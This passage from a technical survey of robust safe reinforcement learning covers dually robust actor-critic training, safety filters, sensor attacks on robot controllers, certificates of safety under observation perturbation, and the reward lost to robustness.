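The dually robust actor-critic (DRAC) implements this procedure with neural networks. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm behind SAC-Lagrangian. A safety adversary learns to lower the safety value, and a performance adversary learns to lower the reward. At each training step, the task policy acts and a randomly chosen adversary disturbs the robot. The program stores the result, then updates the critics, both policies and both adversaries from the stored steps.

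The task policy is trained to increase

Q_r(s, a, w₁) + λ(s)Q_h(s, a, w₂),

where Q_r and Q_h are the estimated reward return and safety value, w₁ comes from the performance adversary and w₂ from the safety adversary. PPO-Lagrangian has one multiplier for the whole policy, but here a network sets a separate λ(s) for each state. In states outside the current invariant set, training pushes λ(s) towards a fixed maximum, so that safety outweighs reward.

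### Experiments with DRAC

Li and colleagues tested DRAC on three simulated tasks with five seeds each.

| Task | Safety requirement | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Pole within 0.2 of upright | Force of up to 0.5, against a control force of up to 1 |
| RacingCar | Stay between two boundaries | Two inputs of up to 0.25, against controls of up to 1 |
| Walker2D | Torso tilt at most 0.25, height between 1.0 and 1.8 | Forces on the torso and both feet |

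They tested every policy under three conditions: with no disturbance, against DRAC's safety adversary, and against its performance adversary. They published learning curves rather than scores, so the comparison mostly shows which methods stayed safe.

| Method | No disturbance | Under either adversary |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with a reward bonus for safety | Violations | Violations |
| The same, trained against a reward adversary | Violations | Violations |
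| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | Safe | Violations |
| Reachable Actor-Critic (RAC) | Safe | Violations |
| SAC-RIS, safety adversary only | Safe | Safe |
| DRAC | Safe | Safe |

RAC's failure is the most informative because RAC also learns an invariant set but assumes that there are no disturbances. In the braking example, RAC is like a car that waits until it is 10 metres from the wall to brake, then needs 12.5 metres to stop.

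SAC-RIS, the group's simpler method, was trained without the performance adversary but stayed safe under it. This agrees with the theory, since a robust invariant set protects against every disturbance within the bounds, whatever the adversary's aim. DRAC, which was trained with the performance adversary, earned considerably more reward than SAC-RIS, so that adversary improved the reward but wasn't needed for safety. DRAC also earned more than RAC and the Lagrangian method when there was no disturbance.

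Li and colleagues had also tested SAC-RIS separately, on a cart-pole and on a simulated quadrotor that had to stay between heights of 0.5 and 1.5. The trained policies had no violations under the learned adversary, while RAC and the Lagrangian method had many. Without disturbances, all three earned similar rewards. However, SAC-RIS had considerable violations during training, so Li and colleagues recommend training only in a simulator.

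Both papers test their methods against the same adversaries used in training. A new adversary trained against the finished policy would be a harder test. Policies trained against the Maximum Cost attack did worse under a different attack.

### What the proof assumes

Li and colleagues prove that dual policy iteration converges to the largest robust invariant set and to the task policy with the highest worst-case reward inside it. The proof assumes finitely many states, actions and disturbances, and exact calculation at each step. Safety values then never fall between rounds and can't exceed the optimum, so they converge. Once the set stops growing, optimizing the task policy reduces to an ordinary game without a safety constraint, for which convergence is a standard result.

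The proof also assumes deterministic dynamics, so the state, action and disturbance together determine the next state. Any randomness must therefore be part of the disturbance and stay within its bounds. Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so if it acts on the braking car, there is some small chance of a crash from any distance.

DRAC keeps none of these guarantees. Its critics estimate values from samples, its adversaries may miss the worst disturbance, and the cap on λ(s) means a large enough reward could still outweigh safety. Errors matter most near the edge of the set. If the critic overestimates the safety value by 0.5 metres, the car brakes 0.5 metres too late, as if its distance sensor were wrong by that amount. Independently checking a finished policy requires the methods in the next section.

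### Filters that correct each action

A safety filter sits between the policy and the robot and changes any unsafe action. It can protect a policy that was trained without regard to safety.

A switching filter lets the policy's action through if the safety value of the next state stays at zero or above for every disturbance. Otherwise a fallback policy takes over. A filter based on a robust control barrier function intervenes earlier and more gradually. It picks the action closest to the one the policy wanted, among those that satisfy

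min over w of V(s′) ≥ β(V(s)).

Here V is the barrier function, which is at least zero on the states to be protected, and β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0 that limits how fast the safety margin may shrink.

Suppose the braking car is 15 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, so its safety value is 2.5, and the policy selects coasting. The filter acts every tenth of a second, and β(V) = 0.9V. Coasting for one step could reduce the value to 1.24, which is above zero, so the switching filter allows it. The barrier filter requires a value of at least 2.25, so it brakes at about 4.0 m/s². If the car keeps coasting, the switching filter applies the full 5 m/s² once the car is 13 metres from the wall.

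Designers often must construct a barrier function by hand from known equations of motion, and most such functions protect only part of the robust invariant set. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the safety value is itself a valid barrier function for the whole set, provided that β(r) ≤ r. This holds because the safety value never falls under the safest action, so at least one action always passes the barrier test. The paper also rewrites the test in terms of a critic Q(s,a,w), so a filter can apply it without equations of motion.

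They trained the critic against an adversary and tested it on a simulated four-legged Unitree Go2 robot with 36 state variables. The adversary could push anywhere on the torso with up to 50 newtons, and a run failed if a corner of the torso came within 10 centimetres of the ground. In 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 100% of runs with the barrier filter, 38% with the switching filter and 16% with no filter.

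With an exact safety value, both filters would be safe. Oh and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in the learned value, which do more harm when the filter waits until the last moment to intervene. A switching filter that intervened at a value slightly above zero might have done better. With 50 safe runs out of 50, the failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. The neural version's guarantee covers only disturbance policies close to the one it learned.

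A filter can also hide a poor policy. *CBF-RL* (2025) compares policies trained with a filter, with a reward term for safety, with both, or with neither. It reports that the policy trained only with the filter got markedly worse once the filter was removed, while the policy trained with both still reached its goal. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces dependence on the filter by training the policy to prefer actions that the filter would allow. Its filter uses a model learned from data and adds a margin for the model's errors, estimated from runs kept out of training. That margin is only reliable where the robot behaves much as it did in those runs.

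### When the filter receives false observations

All the methods so far need the true state. A filter that receives a false state approves actions that are safe in that state but may be unsafe in the true one. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) points out that most of the robust versions of barrier functions also need the true state, so they protect the car from changes in dynamics, such as ice, but not from errors in its measured position.

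Li and colleagues suggest that sensor noise can be treated as another disturbance. This works if the false reading changes the action by no more than the disturbance bound, because the robot then moves as it would under a disturbance allowed for in training. In their example of a point on a line, the bound is 0.5. A false reading that turns full braking into full acceleration changes the action by 2, so the robust invariant set offers no protection against it.

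A filter can instead check every state that is consistent with the reading. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) does this for robots that use a neural network to estimate their state from camera images. An attacker may change every pixel by up to ε. At each step, a verification tool bounds the network's output over all such changes, and the filter widens those bounds by the network's ordinary error to get a box that contains the true state. The filter allows the policy's action only if it is safe from every state in the box and for every disturbance. Otherwise, it chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome.

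In a simulated taxiing test, an aircraft moving at 5 m/s had to stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. An attack with ε = 0.021 steered the aircraft off the runway, but adding the filter prevented this. Each calculation took about 0.03 seconds, well within the 0.1-second control step.

The safety proof for this filter covers systems with a single control input. It also requires that, near the edge of the invariant set, one direction of control is safe for every state in the box. The braking car meets this condition because braking is right wherever the wall is, and uncertainty only makes it stop earlier. A car heading straight for a post doesn't meet it, because the car may be slightly to the left or right of the post, and the best direction to steer depends on which.

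Rober, Jia and How (2026) tested this situation in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, using a simulation with one round obstacle. Filters that required an action to be safe from every possible state often caused hesitation in front of the obstacle. GUARDIAN also allowed some collisions, because its assumption didn't hold. Filters that used only the estimated state plus a safety margin were faster, but most collided more often as the estimation error grew.

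The paper's own filter, DMR-CBF, is a compromise that takes the worst case over all possible states for how the margin would change without control, but uses only the estimated state to decide which way to steer. This lets it commit to one side of the obstacle. It may pick the wrong side, but a quick calculation after each choice can often confirm that the action is safe from every possible state. A second version, NMR-CBF, replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network and loses that check. The table gives the results for a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, in 1,000 runs per condition.

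| Filter | Unsafe runs, error 0.1 | Unsafe runs, error 0.3 | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 81.9% | 0.01 ms |
| Standard barrier | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0.47 ms |
| Fixed margin, small | 0% | 15.5% | 0.51 ms |
| Fixed margin, large | 0% | 3.8% | 0.59 ms |
| Adaptive margin | 0% | 15.7% | 0.54 ms |
| Every possible state (Duality CBF) | 0% | 0% | 45.28 ms |
| DMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
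| NMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The filter that checked every possible state also had no safety violations in this test, and it failed to reach the goal in time in only 2% to 3% of runs. Its main drawback here was computing time. The errors were random offsets that stayed constant during a run, so the zeros in the table don't show that any of these filters would withstand an attacker who chose the error at every step.

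Rober and colleagues also ran NMR-CBF on a real Unitree Go2. The robot underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18%, and they added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. With NMR-CBF, the robot avoided both obstacles in all 10 runs, compared with 7 of 10 with a standard barrier filter. The hardware result alone is weak evidence, because if three collisions were spread at random over the 20 runs, all three would fall in the standard filter's runs about 10% of the time. The designers also knew the size of the errors and set the filter's bounds to cover them.

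An attacker who takes over a sensor needn't respect any such bound. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, assume instead that the attacker controls at most a certain number of sensors and can make them report anything. For every group of sensors that could be the uncompromised ones, their filter finds the states consistent with that group's recent readings. The action must satisfy the barrier condition for all of these states. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) uses the same condition in a setting without measurement noise.

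If one of the braking car's distance sensors reads 20 metres and the other 8, the filter brakes because either reading could be right. But if a drone in a corridor may be next to either the left or the right wall, there may be no action that is safe in both cases. Tan and colleagues therefore guarantee safety only as long as some action meets all the conditions. In their drone tests, the filter commanded zero velocity whenever no action did. This fallback suits a slow drone better than a fast car, which may no longer have room to stop.

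## Proofs that a trained policy stays safe under perturbation

DRAC's policies stayed safe against the adversaries they were tested against, but a stronger adversary might still defeat them. A certificate rules this out because it is a proved bound that holds for every perturbation within the budget, including untested ones.

Surviving an attack does not certify that a policy is safe, because the attack can be much weaker than the worst case, as one was against the regularised Car-Circle policies. *TCRL* trains a neural network to approximate the highest cost return that false readings can cause, but this estimate is not a certificate either, because the network can underestimate that return.

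Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, point out that earlier certificates for reinforcement learning only bounded the reward or showed that the policy's actions would not change. A guarantee on reward does not establish safety. The strongest attacks on Car-Run raised both the reward and the cost, so a proof that the reward can't fall would not have ruled them out.

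A few certificates do bound cost. The Lipschitz bounds described earlier do so if the Lipschitz constant is a proved upper limit and not an estimate from samples. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such bounds to teams of agents. Its bound on the added cost of one step is proportional to the perturbation budget and to the square of the number of agents under attack, so attacking four agents instead of two quadruples the bound.

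### Bounding what the network can output

The most direct approach is to calculate which actions a policy could choose over all the readings in the ball. A program replaces each input with an interval and computes the resulting interval for every unit, layer by layer.

Suppose a reading x lies between −0.05 and 0.05. Two units compute max(0, 2x + 1) and max(0, 2x + 0.5), and the network outputs the difference. The first unit lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the second between 0.4 and 0.6, so the program bounds the output between 0.3 and 0.7, although the true output is always 0.5. The bound is valid but loose because the program treats the two units as independent. Splitting the range of x at zero and bounding each half separately narrows the bound to between 0.4 and 0.6.

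If the bounds exclude every unsafe action, the policy is safe at that reading. If they include both safe and unsafe actions, the program has to split the inputs further. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that the number of pieces can grow exponentially, because the exact problem is NP-hard.

This check covers a single decision, and small errors at many steps can still add up to a crash. To cover a whole run, the program starts with a box of possible states, bounds the actions the policy could take from them, and uses a model of the dynamics to find a new box that contains every possible next state. It repeats this at every step. If no box touches the unsafe region, no run from the starting box can become unsafe.

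Each new box usually includes some states that the car can't reach, and the next step starts from the whole box. If this widened the box by 5% per step, it would double in width after about 15 steps and be 17,000 times as wide after 200. Larger networks make the problem worse. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit at controllers with hundreds of neurons. Its motion planner has millions, so the paper instead verifies a small controller that tracks the planner's output.

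### Certifying that a car avoids unsafe states

Wu and colleagues define safety on the true state because a collision is easy to define from the cars' positions but not from pixels. Their policy sees only images, so one network estimates the positions of nearby vehicles from the image, and another uses those positions to assign a value Q to each action. The car takes the action with the highest value.

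Their algorithm, TASC, looks for the largest perturbation budget at which the car can't enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps:

1. Simulate the run without an adversary. If it is unsafe, the certified budget is zero.
2. At each state, bound the estimated positions over every image within the current budget ε.
3. Bound the value of each action over all those positions. The adversary might be able to cause any action whose upper bound reaches the lower bounds of all the others.
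4. Simulate each of these actions and continue from the resulting states to the end of the horizon.
5. If a branch reaches an unsafe state, return the previous budget. Otherwise, try a larger one.

For example, suppose that at ε = 1/255, one brightness level per pixel, the value of braking lies between 4.1 and 4.9 and that of coasting between 3.0 and 3.8. The car is certain to brake. At 2/255, the ranges widen to 3.6–5.4 and 2.5–4.3 and overlap, so the car might coast. If coasting leads to a crash, the certified budget is 1/255.

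The search covers every action that the adversary can cause, so the certified budget is never too high. It may be too low, because loose bounds add actions that the adversary can't cause. When the method for bounding the networks is deterministic, as it is for limits on how much each pixel can change, the result holds with certainty. However, the proof assumes a known starting state and deterministic dynamics that the program can simulate exactly.

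Wu and colleagues tested TASC on three simulated driving scenarios, with horizons of 5, 10 and 15 steps. They counted a collision, or coming within one unit of distance of another vehicle, as unsafe. At 10 steps, the search explored less than 0.01% of the possible states, partly because it was capped at 500 states. If the car has five actions, as in the standard version of the simulator, the full tree contains about 12 million states, so the cap alone limits the search to about 0.004% of them. The more useful result is that the search rarely reached the cap. A certificate for 15 steps doesn't rule out a crash after that.

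### Averaging the policy over noise

Randomised smoothing does not require analysing the network. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every reading before the policy acts on it. If the noise is large compared with the adversary's changes, the policy receives almost the same distribution of readings with or without the attack.

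The adversary's budget B covers the whole run. The sum of the squares of its changes to every number in every reading may not exceed B². The adversary can observe the run and save its budget for a critical moment.

Suppose an outcome has probability at most p without an adversary. With one, its probability is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + B/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Kumar and colleagues used their theorem to certify reward, but it holds for any yes-or-no outcome of a run, including a constraint violation.

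For example, suppose a smoothed policy completes 10,000 independent test runs of Car-Run without incurring any cost. With 95% confidence, the probability that a run incurs any cost is then at most 0.0003, and Φ⁻¹(0.0003) is about −3.43. A run lasts 200 steps and costs at most 2 per step, or 400 in total, so multiplying the certified probability by 400 bounds the expected cost.

| B/σ | Probability of any cost, at most | Expected cost, at most |
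|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.75% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 7.6% | 30 |
| 3 | 33% | 133 |

With 95% confidence, the policy meets the cost limit of 5 up to B = 1.19σ. This certificate holds only if the deployed car keeps adding the noise and the test runs come from the environment in which it will drive. It doesn't cover ice, for example, if the tests included none.

This budget is small for a long run. Liu and colleagues allowed an error of 0.05 in every number at every step. Even if each reading were a single number, a run of 200 steps would require B = 0.05 × √200, or 0.71, and so noise with σ = 0.59. The undefended Car-Run policy already exceeded its limit under random noise of at most 0.05, so a useful policy would probably not complete 10,000 clean runs with noise that strong.

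The bound is loose for Car-Run because it has to hold in every possible environment. In the worst environment, a single number in the first observation determines whether the run fails, and the adversary uses its whole budget to change that number. Kumar and colleagues proved that the bound is exact in that case, so a tighter bound requires assumptions about the environment.

Rewards were certified with 95% confidence from 10,000 episodes per setting. In the cart-pole task and a one-round version of the video game Pong, the smoothed agent's certified reward was higher than the reward an undefended agent earned under an actual attack. The certificate was useless for a full game of Pong, which continues until one player scores 21 points. This is because the theorem allows for a false reading in the first round to ruin all the later rounds, even though the rounds are almost independent.

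### Bounds on the tail of the return

A bound on the average can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, a different group from the one behind DRAC, instead certify the exponential utility

U = (1/β) ln E[exp(βX)],

where X is the total reward of a run and β is negative. U is roughly the average reward minus |β|/2 times its variance. For β = −0.6, a policy that always earns 0.8 has a utility of 0.80, while one that earns 1 in 80% of runs and nothing in the rest has a utility of 0.75.

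Their method also adds Gaussian noise to the readings. It replaces the set of possible attacks with a larger set of all distributions of runs within a certain divergence of the attack-free distribution. Finding the lowest utility in that set is a convex problem whose dual has only two variables. A small sample of runs is enough to choose their values, because any allowed choice gives a valid bound. The method then estimates the bound from a larger sample, with a margin for sampling error at 99% confidence.

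This is a certificate on reward, but the same method could certify safety if X were minus the cost. For example, if it proved that U is at least −2 for β = −0.6, the expected cost would be at most 2, and the probability of a run with a cost of 10 or more would be at most exp(−0.6 × 8), or about 0.8%. Li and colleagues do not report a certificate on a safety cost.

Their derivation assumes that the adversary falsifies only the first reading. This restriction is probably unnecessary, because Kumar and colleagues' theorem covers changes at every step and implies the same limits on divergence. A more serious weakness is the size of the enlarged set. In the simulated lunar landing task, σ was 0.05 and the perturbation budgets went up to 1. Within this set, for one of the two types of budget tested, the adversary can move 38% of the probability to the worst runs at a budget of 0.05, and 95% at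 0.2. Over most of the tested range, that certificate can therefore guarantee little more than the lowest possible utility.

### Whether a loose certificate is still useful

A certificate that is too loose to prove safety might still show which of several policies is safest. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides figures that can test this. Its method, VIA, trains a robot to limit its average cost in the worst tenth of runs. The paper compares VIA with six other methods in a simulated arena with eight obstacles.

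After training, He and colleagues took the states from recorded runs and bounded the robot's speed and turning rate for readings that were off by up to 0.01. They then simulated nine actions from within those bounds for one control step, and a state passed if none led to a collision. Only the bounds on the actions are proved, and they state that the test does not prove safety over a whole run.

| Method | Runs with a collision | Average cost | States that passed |
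|---|---|---|---|
| VIA | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |
| RCPO | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| WCSAC | 12.0% | 1.79 | 95.6% |
| TD7 | 12.0% | not reported | 95.1% |
| TD3 | 15.0% | not reported | 98.4% |
| CVaR-CPO | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3% |

He and colleagues argue that average cost misses risks that verification reveals, because RCPO has a lower cost than VIA but fewer states that pass. However, across all five methods with a reported cost, the two measures predict the ranking by collisions equally well. Ranking by average cost swaps only the best two methods, and ranking by pass rate swaps only the worst two. The pass rate clearly fails for TD3, which has the second-highest rate in the table even though the robot collided in 15% of runs. These collisions happened without an adversary, so they test robustness only indirectly.

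The pass rate is an average over states, so it can be high even when many runs contain a failed state. The check takes 2.5 seconds per state and 3.8 minutes per run, which implies about 91 states per run, so even VIA's 99.1% pass rate leaves an average of almost one failed state per run. In runs that ended in a collision, between 85% and 94% of states passed, depending on the method. On a real robot, VIA's collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8.0%, while its pass rate was almost unchanged at 99.2%. The check is also too slow to run while the robot drives, even though the policy's hidden layers had only 26 units.

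There is better evidence that certificates can guide training. Wu and colleagues trained some policies with a loss that includes the bounds on the network's outputs. One such method, PSRL-Hybrid, consistently combined high reward with a useful certified budget, whereas undefended policies and ordinary adversarial training gave no meaningful certificate. Loose bounds do less harm here, because a larger certified budget is a real guarantee even if the policy may withstand much larger perturbations. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) similarly trains policies to maximise the perturbation size they can provably withstand, but its guarantee covers reward rather than safety.

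Li and colleagues used their certificate to choose how risk-averse training should be. In the lunar landing task, the certified reward generally improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. They explain this pattern using the example of a machine that wears out. A moderately risk-averse policy repairs the machine earlier, so a slightly wrong reading of its condition is less likely to delay a necessary repair. An extremely risk-averse policy wastes money on unnecessary repairs.

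## What robustness costs in reward

A policy that stays within its cost limit under every allowed perturbation usually earns less than an ordinary safe policy when there is no perturbation. The price of robustness is this loss of nominal reward:

price = V_r(π*) − V_r(π_rob).

Here π* is the highest-reward policy that meets the cost limit in the nominal environment, and π_rob is a policy that meets the limit under every allowed perturbation. Both reward returns are measured in the nominal environment. In the two-state example of Ma and colleagues, the reward falls from 1.90 to 1.81, a reduction of about 5%.

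The reward given up for robustness differs from the reward that a single policy loses when noise or an attack begins. Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022) call the latter loss the robustness regret in *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives upper bounds on a similar quantity, the gap between a policy's nominal and worst-case performance. A car that always stands still has no robustness regret, because false readings can't change what it does, but it gives up all the reward that π* would have earned.

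### Why the price can't be negative at the optimum

If the adversary may report the true state, or if the uncertainty set contains the nominal model, then the nominal case is one of the cases in which a robustly feasible policy must meet its limit. π* has the highest nominal reward of all policies that meet the limit in the nominal case, so the nominal reward lost by using π_rob instead of π* is zero or positive, whatever objective the designer used to choose π_rob.

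The best nominal reward that a robustly feasible policy can earn never rises as the perturbation budget grows, because a larger budget can rule out policies but cannot make new ones feasible. Requiring robustness loses no reward if π* is already robustly feasible, for example because the fastest route runs far from any wall. It loses all the reward if standing still is the only safe behaviour.

The proof fails if the designer leaves out the nominal case. A car prepared only for icy roads might break its safety limit on a dry road and earn more reward there than π*.

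Trained policies can also appear to contradict the proof, because training seldom finds the optimum. Suppose the best safe policy earns 600, ordinary training reaches 560, and robust training happens to reach 570. The measured loss of reward from robustness is then −10, although the robust policy still earns 30 less than the optimum.

### Nominal rewards of defended policies

Liu and colleagues give the rewards of their trained policies without an attack. The percentages compare each training method with undefended training.

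| Task | Undefended | Trained against Maximum Cost | Change | Change, trained against Maximum Reward | Change, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 506 | −10% | −11% | −5% |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 615 | −12% | −15% | 0% |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 263 | −24% | −35% | −2% |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 122 | −35% | −34% | +6% |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 270 | −40% | −39% | −2% |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 310 | −56% | −49% | −15% |

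Training against the Maximum Cost attack lost about a quarter of the reward or more in four of the six tasks, so Liu and colleagues are generous in writing that adversarial training maintains high rewards in most tasks. Regularisation lost much less reward, but the regularised policies exceeded the cost limit under attack in every task, so their small losses don't measure how much reward a policy gives up to stay safe.

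Robustness reduced reward more in the Circle tasks than in the Run tasks for all three robots. No experiment isolates the reason, but the reward formulas suggest a possible one. In the Run task, keeping away from the side boundaries doesn't reduce the reward, so only the margin below the speed limit does. In the Circle task, distance from the circle also reduces the reward, so a robot that keeps a margin from the edge of the safe region loses reward on part of every lap. If it also slows down, the two reductions multiply. For example, driving 20% slower and losing 25% to distance would leave 60% of the reward, which is what remained in Car-Circle.

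Two defended policies earned more reward than the undefended ones. Training with random noise raised the reward in Drone-Circle from 707 to 729, and regularisation raised it in Ant-Circle from 187 to 198. The nominal cost also fell, from 4.55 to 1.20 in Drone-Circle and from 4.47 to 3.40 in Ant-Circle. Both reward gains are well within one standard deviation, but if they are real, the undefended policies were not optimal.

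### Rewards under attack

An attack can wipe out the undefended policy's advantage. The table gives the rewards under the Maximum Cost attack.

| Task | Undefended | Trained against Maximum Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 625 | 553 |
| Ant-Run | 693 | 675 |
| Drone-Run | 340 | 272 |
| Ant-Circle | 186 | 124 |
| Car-Circle | 248 | 264 |
| Drone-Circle | 153 | 394 |

The undefended policy clearly fell behind only in Drone-Circle. In Car-Circle the two policies were about equal, and in Ant-Run the undefended policy's lead shrank from 88 to 18. In the other three tasks it kept most or all of its lead but broke the cost limit.

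Reward alone is therefore a weak argument for robust training. Even in Drone-Circle, the defended policy earns more on average only if more than 62% of runs are under attack. Cost is a much stronger argument, because the undefended drone's average cost is already 4.55 without an attack and exceeds the limit of 5 if the Maximum Cost attack affects more than about 2.3% of runs.

### Rewards under changed dynamics

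A robust policy can also make up the reward it lost in training when the physics changes. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) limits the highest cost along a run instead of the total. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, this method earned less reward during training, but under perturbed dynamics it stayed safe and earned the most reward of the methods compared. SPiDR's more cautious policy likewise earned more reward on the real race car.

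The method looks for the policy with the lowest value of

max{L(π)/β, C(π) − b}.

L is the worst-case loss, the negative of the reward return, on a scale from 0 to 1/(1−γ). C is the worst-case peak cost, b is the limit, and β is a large constant. While the peak cost is well over the limit, the second term is larger, so training lowers the cost. Once the policy is safe, training improves the reward.

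The best policy for the original robust problem, the robust optimum, has a peak cost of at most b, so its value is L/β. The policy with the lowest value has no greater loss than the robust optimum, and its peak cost exceeds b by at most 1/(β(1−γ)). With γ = 0.99 and β = 10,000, the excess is at most 0.01. The method therefore guarantees at least as much reward as the robust optimum, but it allows a small violation of the cost limit. The robust optimum may still earn less than π* in the nominal environment.

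The earlier experiments with changed dynamics also don't measure how much reward robustness sacrifices when the dynamics stay the same. Queeney and colleagues' optimal-transport method and R3C both earned more reward than their non-robust counterparts, but those results are averages over altered environments. They show that robustness can increase reward when the dynamics change.

### Sources of the loss

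An example in which a car can take one of three routes separates the causes of the lost reward. On ice, the car could exceed its cost limit on route A, but not on B or C.

| Route | Reward on a dry road | Reward on ice | Within the limit on ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | No |
| B | 90 | 50 | Yes |
| C | 80 | 70 | Yes |

The robust constraint rules out A, which lowers the reward on a dry road by at least 10. A designer who maximises the nominal reward then chooses B, while one who maximises the worst-case reward chooses C and gives up another 10. Preparing for thicker ice than will ever occur might rule out B as well, forcing even the first designer to take C. Finally, training may produce a policy that has not learned the chosen route properly and earns only 65.

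**A robust constraint leaves fewer feasible policies.** In the two-state example, this accounts for the whole loss of 0.09, because the nominal and worst-case objectives lead to the same robust policy. In Car-Run, the Maximum Cost attack adds 47 to the defended car's reward. A car this sensitive can earn at most about 514 without an attack if it is to stay at or below the undefended car's normal speed under attack. The defended car earns 506, so most of its loss seems to be a margin that its sensitivity requires. This is a rough inference from average speeds.

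Liu and colleagues measure reward under attack throughout adversarial training, so the objective doesn't directly encourage good performance when observations are accurate. In Drone-Circle, the policy trained against the Maximum Cost attack earned a reward of 394 under that attack and 310 without it. The spread is wide, but training under attack would be expected to produce a difference in this direction.

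*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar specialisation on HalfCheetah. Policies trained against one fixed attack strength did well at that strength, but their robustness carried over poorly to much weaker or stronger attacks. Neither experiment changes only the objective while keeping the constraint the same, so the size of this loss is unknown.

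**Oversized budgets and uncertainty sets.** Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, varied the strength of an adversary that interferes with the agent's actions. The robot carries out

(1−α) × the agent's action + α × the adversary's action.

With α = 0.01, the robots earned about as much reward in the training environment as they did without an adversary. With α = 0.2, the reward fell markedly in some tasks, including Hopper and HalfCheetah. The reward generally fell as α rose, though not with every increase. Yet most robots trained with the stronger adversary coped better when their mass changed, so a designer can't simply choose the weakest adversary.

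Their own method adjusts α during training according to the distance between the two actions. The published formula raises α when the distance falls, but the explanation describes the opposite. In most tasks, the method earned training rewards close to those of soft actor-critic without an adversary, while a fixed α gave lower rewards. Part of that difference may be temporary, because the adversary was still interfering when the program recorded the rewards.

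An uncertainty set that is too large can keep the agent from earning any reward. Schott and colleagues tested a grid world with one rewarding goal among cells that end the run with a penalty. Ordinary planning found a path to the goal. Robust planning with a large uncertainty set avoided that path because, in the worst case, the agent would slip into a penalty cell.

Some of the policies that Liu and colleagues regularised with observations perturbed by their own attacks learned almost nothing. In Drone-Run, the version trained with the Maximum Reward attack earned a reward of 0.3, compared with 346 for the undefended policy. In Ant-Run it earned 114, compared with 703, and still had an average cost of 6.63 without an attack, so it was neither useful nor safe. The version trained with the Maximum Cost attack earned 383 in Ant-Run with a standard deviation of 257, which suggests that some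 training runs succeeded and others failed. Robustness did not require these losses in Ant-Run, since the adversarially trained policies there earned about 600 and had lower costs under attack. It is less clear whether robustness required the loss in Drone-Run, because the policy that earned 0.3 had no cost under attack, while both adversarially trained policies exceeded the cost limit under the Maximum Reward attack.

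### Methods that protect the reward

A designer can limit in advance how much reward to give up for robustness. Jarne Ornia and colleagues do this with lexicographic objectives, which are optimized in order of priority. Training first maximizes reward, then looks for the most robust policy whose reward is within a set tolerance of that maximum. A multiplier enforces this minimum reward in the same way that λ enforces a cost limit.

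The robustness penalty measures how much the action probabilities change when noise alters the observation. On its own, this penalty would favour a policy that ignores its observations. The floor on reward rules out such a policy if its reward is too low.

They tested the method on three grid tasks with a tolerance of 1%. The agent had to find a target while avoiding lava or moving obstacles. The table gives the median reward over ten PPO training runs, both without noise and with uniform random noise. The regularised policies come from Zhang and colleagues' method.

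| Task | Noise | Undefended | Lexicographic | Regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | None | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| | Uniform | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| LavaCrossing | None | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| | Uniform | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| DynamicObstacles | None | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| | Uniform | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.45 |

The lexicographic policies became much more robust while losing almost no nominal reward. The 2% loss in LavaCrossing exceeds the tolerance, but each training run sets its reward floor from its own estimate of the best reward, and the guarantee applies only once training has converged. The noise was random and of the same kind used in the penalty, so the test provides little evidence about robustness to an adversary.

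Schott and colleagues weaken the attack where it would do too much damage, so that the agent can still earn the reward. In their example of a narrow bridge, an agent that can take another route with little loss of reward learns to do so when attacks near the bridge are strong. But if the agent has to cross, it learns nothing from an attack that makes crossing impossible.

An attack is α-reward-preserving if an agent that adapts to it can still achieve

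worst-case return + α × (nominal return − worst-case return)

after every state and action. This α is a share of the reward, unrelated to the adversary's strength in the previous experiment. For example, if the nominal return is 100, the worst-case return is 20 and α is 0.6, the attack must leave a return of at least 68 within reach.

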